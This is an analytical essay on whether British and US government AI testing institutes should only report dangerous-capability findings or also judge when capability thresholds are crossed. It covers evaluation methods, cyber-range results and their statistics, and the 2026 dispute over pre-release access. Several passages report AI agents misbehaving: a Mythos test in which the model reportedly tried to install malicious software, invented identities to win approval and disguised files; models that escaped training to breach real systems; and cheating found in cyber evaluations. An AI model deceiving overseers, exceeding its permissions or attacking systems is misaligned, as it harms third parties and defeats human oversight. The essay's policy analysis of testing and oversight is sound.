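# Should government AI testing institutes advise on dangerous capability lines or judge when they are crossed?

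## The institutes and the lines they test against

Government AI testing institutes examine the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both work mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models, and neither can stop a release. They measure what a model can do and pass on the results. The open question is whether they should also rule that a model has become dangerous enough to require extra safeguards, a delay or a halt.

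### Frontier models, evaluations and capability lines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The British government acknowledged from the start that people disagree about the term "frontier AI". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also puts narrower systems within the institute's scope if they have a high potential for harm.

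An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, described four techniques. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow first assessment. In red-teaming, specialists probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Human uplift studies compare how far people get at a harmful task using the model with how far they get using existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a goal and let it plan and act with little supervision.

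Agent evaluations can also reveal behaviour that nobody requested. *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (Eastern Eye, August 2026) describes an AISI test of Anthropic's model Mythos. Without specific instructions, the model reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless. Researchers halted the test after about an hour.

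Two of AISI's earliest studies illustrate the kind of results its tests produce. In one, AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits assessed how far language models might help a novice carry out a cyber attack. Specialists divided an attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or extracting data, and scored the models on each task against expert performance. They concluded that the models then in use might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The scores rested on expert judgement, and the study did not include a comparison group working without a model, so it could not show how much the models added. In the other study, AISI staff tracked how accurately a set of models answered 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023.

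Neither result settles whether a model is too dangerous. Deciding that requires a capability line, or threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards, delay or a halt is supposed to follow. A line for cyber attack might be the point where a model can break into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. A line for biological weapons might be the point where a model could help a person with ordinary laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen that they couldn't make without it.

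A score of 60 per cent on a question set is weak evidence of whether a model has crossed such a biological line. Knowing facts about microbes is different from growing them, and the same facts may be available through a web search. AISI found that models and web search often gave users broadly the same information. In some cases the models could also coach a user and troubleshoot, which web search could not, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. The test score, reported with its conditions and uncertainty, is a finding. Saying whether it puts a model over a line is a line judgment, which takes a further step of reasoning.

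### How the two institutes began

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. DSIT said it wanted a public body to do this work because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. It also said that tests that touch on national security draw on sensitive knowledge that only governments can access.

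The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but the 2023 plan had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects for testing, so the institute's written remit did narrow.

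AISI's place in government has also changed. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, announced that the government would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, compared with two dozen researchers in early 2024. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that ministers promised it a further £120 million in October 2026.

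The Biden administration created the American body, the US AI Safety Institute, also in 2023 (Expansión, *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno*, 2026). It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It stayed there when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced in June 2025 that it would become CAISI (NIST, 2025). In the department's statement, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

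The centre was renamed again in 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term, "super intelligence". The centre's official page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The main sentence of its mandate is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is still better known by its earlier abbreviation, CAISI.

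CAISI is much smaller than AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and notes that it has no permanent head. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, adds half of a two-year government loan and puts the year's total at about $15 million. On Transformer's figures, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, but he told a House hearing in July that it really needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the same hearing that the government struggled to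 recruit testers who could earn far more in private firms.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations on this budget by May 2026, some on models that developers had not yet released. But size affects which role an institute can take on. An institute that only advises can choose which models to test, as AISI did in 2024, when it lacked the capacity to test every released model and selected them by estimated risk. If developers had to wait for an institute's ruling, it would have to test every model within its remit, and on time.

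Other governments have set up similar bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted that Japan and Singapore had institutes by 2024, when the European Union's AI Office was also preparing to evaluate frontier models. The AI Security Institute has since counted ten such institutes, and in May 2026 it announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings.

### Who writes the lines

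Most capability lines in use today are in developers' own safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer states which dangers it will test for, what level of ability counts as serious for each, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under such a framework, the developer tests a new model before release for, say, skill at cyber attack. Its staff compare the results with the level of ability the framework describes. If they conclude that the model has reached that level, the framework calls for stronger precautions. These can include tighter filters on what users may ask, limits on who gets access, better protection against theft of the model, or a delay in release until the other precautions are ready.

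The developer therefore writes the line and can later rewrite it. It also runs its own tests, judges whether the model has crossed the line, and decides whether to release the model. AISI and CAISI supply further evidence, which the developer weighs alongside its own. This arrangement has practical advantages, since the developer knows the model best, can test it throughout training, and can redraft a line faster than a legislature could. Its weakness is that the company making the judgment stands to lose if it finds that the model has crossed the line. DSIT also pointed out in 2023 that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Two companies might both report that a model falls short of the line after running quite different tests against differently worded lines.

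Governments have begun to draw their own lines, in general terms. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a negotiated text on abilities that models should not exhibit without appropriate mitigations. It named offensive capabilities relating to chemical and biological weapons, and the potential to evade human oversight. At the time, the institute was still working with companies, academics and other governments on specific thresholds. Such thresholds are hard to set. In 2024 AISI said its misuse tests were meant to assess how far models "meaningfully lower barriers" for people who want to cause harm. Turning that phrase into a threshold means deciding how much help is meaningful, for whom, and compared with what.

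### Adviser or arbiter

In this debate, an adviser reports its findings and leaves others to decide whether a model has crossed a line and whether to release it. An arbiter judges whether the line has been crossed, and others must accept or act on that judgment. Suppose AISI finds that a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in three runs out of ten. As an adviser, it would give the developer and ministers that figure and the test conditions. As an arbiter, it could run the same tests, but it would also say that the model had crossed the cyber line, and the developer would then have to adopt the precautions attached to that line.

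Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) as an adviser. In a February 2024 statement, AISI wrote that it was "not a regulator" and that it served as "a supplementary layer of oversight". It did not aim to declare any system safe, accepted no responsibility for developers' release decisions, and did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already said that evaluations were neither a pass/fail test nor a set of conditions for deployment.

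Part of the reason was scientific. AISI described safety testing as a young science with virtually no established standards of best practice, and DSIT warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do. AISI also kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. An adviser can work with uncertain tests and confidential methods, but an arbiter would find them harder to defend, because a developer whose launch it blocked would want to know how it had reached its ruling and how sure it was.

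By late 2026 neither government had moved its institute out of the advisory role. Eastern Eye noted in August that AISI neither approves nor bans models. CAISI's tasks are testing, research and guidance, and Transformer reported in July that no federal official or developer had a legal duty to heed it. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That month he also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, which left the judgment with the developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on AI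 developers.

The matter became urgent in 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and training and into real systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, and ITPro reports that they gained access to its production database. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, as The Straits Times reported. Such harm can occur before any release decision, so judging only at release whether a model has crossed a line may be too late to prevent it.

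## Measuring, judging, deciding and enforcing are different acts

Applying a capability line to a model involves six separate acts. Someone has to set the line, design a test, run it, compare the result with the line, decide what happens to the model, and enforce that decision. One organisation can do all six, as developers largely do now, or several can share them. An adviser and an arbiter differ in how many of these acts they perform.

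### The six acts

Setting the line means stating how much dangerous ability is too much and what follows when a model has it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's "High" line for cyber attack, which a model reaches by removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Evidence can inform such a line but can't settle it alone, because the choice depends on how much danger people are willing to accept.

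Designing the test means turning the line into tasks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision the test will inform. The designers then describe the likely attackers, identify the abilities that would make a critical difference to them, and set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. The tasks should cover that level and a margin around it. The designers also choose how many attempts the model gets and what counts as success.

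Measuring means running the test and reporting the finding. For example, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from April 2026.

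Judging whether a line has been crossed means comparing the finding with the line's wording. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Somebody has to judge whether such a network resembles a "reasonably hardened" target, and whether three successes in ten amount to automation.

The release decision is the choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold a model, and it requires more information than judging whether the model has crossed a capability line. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having High cyber capability in its system card, the safety document it published with the model in April 2026. Its internal safety advisory group separately found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and OpenAI released the model.

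Enforcing means checking that the developer does what the decision or the law requires, and penalising it if it does not. California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework but, as Anterola and colleagues point out, not for missing a standard common to all companies.

| Act | Question it settles | Adviser | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the line | How much ability is too much, and what follows? | No | No |
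| Designing the test | Which tasks and conditions would reveal that ability? | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring | What did the model do under those conditions? | Yes | Yes |
| Making the line judgment | Does the result put the model over the line? | No | Yes |
| Taking the release decision | Does the developer deploy, delay, restrict or withhold it? | No | No |
| Enforcing | Did the developer comply, and what happens if not? | No | No |

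An adviser may also comment on where a line should lie, as long as someone else sets it. The table shows only one difference between the two roles, but that difference can give an arbiter further powers. If the line is vague, whoever applies it decides in practice where it lies. If a law automatically delays release when the line is crossed, the arbiter's judgment also settles much of the release decision. An arbiter applying a precise line with mild consequences would therefore have far less power than one applying a vague line that could stop a launch.

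### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The lines discussed so far are mostly capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general form, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

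Other industries put numbers on acceptable risk. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also distinguish compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to pick out models for stricter rules. Training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

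Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds a better foundation than capability thresholds but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They propose using both. A company or regulator first states the acceptable risk. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding whether to release the model. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable risk.

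Anterola and colleagues tried part of this for cyber attacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success, with and without AI assistance, then added up the differences. Starting from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime costs, they calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To bring that increase below $1 billion, restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

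These figures illustrate a method and are too uncertain to serve as forecasts. The $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, most of the other inputs are the paper's own assumptions, and the calculation omits the benefit of AI to defenders. But it shows why a risk threshold is harder for an institute to judge than a capability threshold. The same model could exceed the acceptable risk if anyone can use it, but not if only the developer's staff can. An institute can judge a capability threshold largely from tests of the model. For a risk threshold, it would also need to know who will get access, how often impostors pass identity checks, and how well the developer protects the model from theft.

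Google DeepMind's line for cyber attack is closer to a risk threshold, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High line but not Google DeepMind's on the same test result.

### What the results on "The Last Ones" can support

After the first Mythos Preview test, AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

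Published counts for GPT-5.5 differ. Anterola and colleagues give 2 of 10 and cite page 33 of OpenAI's system card, but on that page OpenAI reports AISI's result as 1 of 10. OpenAI still gave 1 of 10 in the web version at the end of May. The card describes testing before release. AISI's later count, from May, is 3 of 10. AISI did not explain the increase, but it may have tested a different version or made new attempts. The best figures are therefore 1 of 10 for the result OpenAI published at release and 3 of 10 for AISI's May result.

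Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For 6 successes in 10, the Clopper–Pearson method sets the lower end at the rate where 6 or more successes would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end at the rate where 6 or fewer would. This interval runs from 26 to 88 per cent. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from 7 to 65 per cent. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the model's success rate is constant.

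If a rule-setter had set the line at "completes half of runs", the judgment would depend on how the rule treats uncertainty, because both intervals include 50 per cent.

| Rule for judging the line | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Over the line if the observed share is at least half | Not over | Over |
| Over the line only if the whole interval is above half | Not over | Not over |
| Over the line unless the whole interval is below half | Over | Over |

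All three rules are defensible. The strict one in the second row protects developers from false alarms, and the cautious one in the third row protects the public from missed dangers. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would score 6 or more in about 38 per cent of ten-run tests and 3 or fewer in about 17 per cent. An institute that reports "6 of 10" has measured the model properly but has not judged whether it is over the line.

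More attempts would narrow the interval. If the model kept succeeding 60 per cent of the time, the lower end would reach 50 per cent after roughly 100 attempts. Running ten times as many attempts would be expensive, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

The same caution applies to comparing the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. If both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, the average of the two results, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", gave AISI better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it.

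### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Anterola and colleagues use these two models to show how a company's choice of lines affects which safeguards a model triggers. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, which triggered formal safeguards. Mythos Preview did at least as well on AISI's test but triggered no formal cyber safeguards, because Anthropic's policy had no line for cyber attack.

The policy wording they reproduce supports the point about Anthropic. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed cyber attack as a possible serious risk but said the threshold and required safeguards were unclear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. The gap was specific to cyber attack. Anthropic did have lines for chemical and biological weapons, and it kept Mythos Preview at the level it had already said earlier models had crossed.

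Anterola and colleagues write that OpenAI launched a Trusted Access programme in response to the classification, but according to its card, OpenAI expanded a programme that began with an earlier model. The programme lets verified security workers use abilities that are blocked for other users. Anterola and colleagues also describe GPT-5.5's result as clearly crossing a line fixed in advance, but OpenAI's line specifies no number of completed runs on "The Last Ones". OpenAI relied partly on an internal test in which GPT-5.5 found credible weaknesses in well-protected software but never produced a complete working attack. It took this as evidence that the model was High but not yet Critical, the next level.

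Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview without a formal line. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model was too powerful for general release, and The Decoder says the newer checkpoint went to partners. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 broadly but restricted its riskiest cyber uses.

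The claim is therefore true of formal safeguard levels, but wrong if it implies that Anthropic did nothing. Anthropic's informal decision restricted access more than OpenAI's formal one did. However, outsiders could check OpenAI's decision against a published standard, which they couldn't do for Anthropic's because it had published no cyber standard.

### Where measurement already contains judgment

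The six acts are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because the choices an institute makes while measuring can change whether a model counts as having crossed a line.

Testers choose how much effort to put into improving a model's performance with better instructions, extra training, software tools or more computing. Finding out what a model can do in this way is called elicitation. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called it an open question how far tests could bring out a system's full abilities, and said the institute was a long way from claiming that its tests showed the most a motivated user could get from a system.

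The computing budget alone can change whether a model is judged to have crossed a line. For one set of cyber tasks, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them over time, and acknowledged that this understated their abilities. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. If the line were "reliably solves all six", GPT-5.5 would cross it only without the limit, which AISI had chosen for a different purpose.

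The scoring rule also affects the result. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 67 per cent when each attempt counted separately and 90 per cent when one success in five attempts was enough, according to the OpenAI card. In OpenAI's own network simulations, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. A model that succeeds in one trial in ten would pass about four times out of five. Testers also have to decide how to treat runs in which the model cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

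A second difficulty arises when testers already know the line. Gekker and colleagues advise that they should know it, because a test unconnected to any decision is of little use. In their example, an official worries that software developers working inside critical infrastructure might use AI to attack it. Testers can leave out finding the target, which an insider already knows, and concentrate on moving through the network undetected. That makes the test relevant, but the verdict then depends partly on how the designers picture the attacker. If they imagine an outsider, the same model may fail at a stage that the insider test omits.

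Readers may also mistake the wording of a published result for a judgment. In its April report, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview showed "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished none of its ten. If both models had the same 15 per cent success rate, the average of the two results, a gap that large would still occur in about one comparison in nine, so the completed runs alone don't show a statistically significant improvement. "Significant" is easier to justify in its everyday sense, because Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. But a reader who knows that a policy uses "significant" to describe help to attackers could take the word as a hint about whether the model has crossed the policy's line.

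The external testers in OpenAI's system card differed in how far they interpreted their results. Irregular, a private security company, concluded that GPT-5.5 may remove some existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. That is almost the wording of OpenAI's High line, so Irregular came close to judging whether the model had crossed it, without formally being asked to. AISI judged that the result might indicate an ability to attack small company networks with weak security, once someone had gained access to them. That is also an interpretation, but it describes the kind of target and leaves the reader to compare it with the line.

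These cases support the objection that pure measurement is impossible. An institute could avoid trouble with a developer by setting a small computing budget for its tests, or raise the alarm by counting a single success in many attempts, without mentioning a capability line. On this view, an adviser already judges, and calling it an adviser only makes its judgments harder to see.

An institute can decide how it will interpret test results before it sees them, and apply the same rules to every model. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds agreed while the test is being designed, so that experts do not argue about them once a decision about a particular model depends on the answer. In 2024, AISI also said it hoped eventually to define in advance which results would count as above each threshold. Testers would still exercise judgment, but before they knew which company it would affect.

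Anterola and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for "The Last Ones". Testers would fix the number of attempts, the 100-million-token budget and the supporting software beforehand. The rule would trigger extra safeguards if the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of runs completed were above zero, as it would have been for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Under such a rule, an adviser could publish the number of completed runs, and anyone could work out from it whether a model had crossed the line.

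The rule protects less against chance results than intended. The lower end of that interval is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run would trigger the safeguards. But a model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts would have about a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten and avoiding the safeguards. Choosing ten attempts or a hundred is therefore a decision about how much risk of missing a dangerous capability is acceptable. Fixing the number in advance lets others see and dispute that decision before a launch depends on it.

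Even a good rule needs revising as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt in the capped test, so those tasks can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. AISI is building simulations with active defences, and whoever sets a line on them will already know roughly how current models perform. A rule's wording also becomes outdated. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many existing models would cross its upper line for chemical and biological weapons if the line were read literally. Anthropic rejected that reading, judged Opus 4.7 to be below the line and said it would probably revise the text. It may be right that the wording was a poor guide to the danger, but it decided what its own line meant after testing a model it was about to release.

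## Testing by consent: what the institutes cannot compel

An institute can test a model against a capability line only if it has the model. Before release, only the developer can supply it, so AISI and CAISI depend on developers for pre-deployment access. Both have had a good deal of such access, but in autumn 2026 Britain found that AISI's access also depended on the White House.

### Four missing powers

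As of early December 2026, no statute lets AISI or CAISI demand a model or information about it, publish results against the developer's wishes, or delay a release. Agreements and informal practice partly make up for these missing powers.

Voluntary agreements mostly fill the first gap. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a House of Commons hearing on 8 July at which the MP Charlie Maynard told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that AISI had no statutory power to make companies hand over models before release. Narayan did not contest this but replied that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had pre-release access by statute. He also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and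 that AISI had evaluated all their recent core models.

Even a developer that cooperates can limit what testers learn. Maynard pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify how effective GPT-5.5's final configuration was. He said it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both could be right, because AISI can test a model but have too little time, or test a different version from the one released to the public. It has no legal right to more time or to the final version.

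The second gap is information that testers can't get from the model itself, such as the results of the developer's own tests or a record of earlier misbehaviour. Developers share some of this voluntarily, and both governments have begun to ask for more information about incidents. President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story that gives no legal basis for the demand. Three days later Narayan promised amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting serious incidents and near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security warned that the effect would depend on which organisations the rules covered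 and how they defined "frontier" and "incident". Incident reports would also give an institute no information about a model that had not yet caused an incident.

Publication is less clear-cut, because a government body doesn't normally need a special power to publish its own research. Any obstacle is more likely to come from a promise of confidentiality to the developer. In practice, developers often accept publication. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Some of AISI's results also appear in developers' system cards, though the developers control what those say and when they come out. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but it didn't need the company's help because anyone can download them. None of these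 cases shows what would happen if an American developer objected to the publication of an unwelcome result.

The fourth gap is the power to delay a release. Neither institute has it, so each can only use persuasion. When Maynard said that Britain could not stop the models from being released, Narayan agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models". Britain intended this limit when it set up AISI as an adviser.

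The US government can restrict a model even when CAISI, its testing institute, can't. Earlier in 2026, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story from September. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models.

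### What the American agreements provide

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the memoranda, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release and collaborate with the companies on evaluation research. The institute also planned to give them feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart on recommendations, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

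Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these memoranda were not legally binding. If Anthropic had declined to supply its next model, the institute could have complained or negotiated, but it could not have gone to court to enforce the promise.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST calls the three newer arrangements "agreements" and does not say whether any part of them is binding.

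The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure capabilities that safeguards can hide. If a model with its normal safeguards refuses to write malicious software, testers learn that the refusal worked on that occasion, but not how good the software would have been if a user had bypassed the safeguards or a thief had copied the model and removed them.

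CAISI can also test models in classified settings. Specialists from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A weapons specialist could therefore help test a model without revealing secret knowledge to its developer.

The 2026 announcement puts more weight on national security than the 2024 one and does not mention the British institute. NIST says the agreements are for sharing information, encouraging "voluntary product improvements", and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. A developer that receives a worrying result is free to leave the product unchanged.

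NIST summarised the May agreements but did not publish their text, so many of the terms are not public. The summary omits how long before release a developer must supply a model, which versions it must supply, whether it can veto publication, and how either side can end the arrangement. NIST also did not say which terms of the 2024 memoranda had changed. It reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but did not list the models, say how many evaluations took place before release, or say whether any result led a developer to change or postpone a model. The total is therefore evidence that CAISI has been active, but only weak evidence of how thorough the tests were or how much influence they had.

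### The interruption to British access in autumn 2026

In spring 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. But at the July hearing Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, said that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks.

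Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. ITPro, drawing on a Financial Times report, wrote that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Unnamed people told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

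ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes a letter to Byrne in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that Anthropic "made clear" at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations is not on the record.

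On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. The US official explained that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

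A British official, also unnamed, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The request was probably real, since officials in both governments confirmed it. The claim that it applied to every new frontier model is harder to assess, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. American testers may have reviewed Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

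Anthropic may have been following the request in its handling of Mythos 5.1, as Mint inferred, or it may have been responding to an earlier American restriction or have made the decision itself. The press accounts do not give the date of the request, and Politico's report appeared more than three weeks after the launch.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. According to The Straits Times, representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. The next day Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers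 to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release.

Infosecurity Magazine went further than the evidence when it described this as a resumption of testing after the Trump administration had blocked access by any testing body outside the United States. Politico had reported a request to two companies to wait for an American review, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only model Narayan named, Argon, belongs to Google, which was not one of those two companies. His speech therefore confirms that AISI was testing new models in October, but not that it had received Mythos 5.1 or any other model that OpenAI or Anthropic had held back.

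The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The request may have come earlier, and AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 at the beginning of September.

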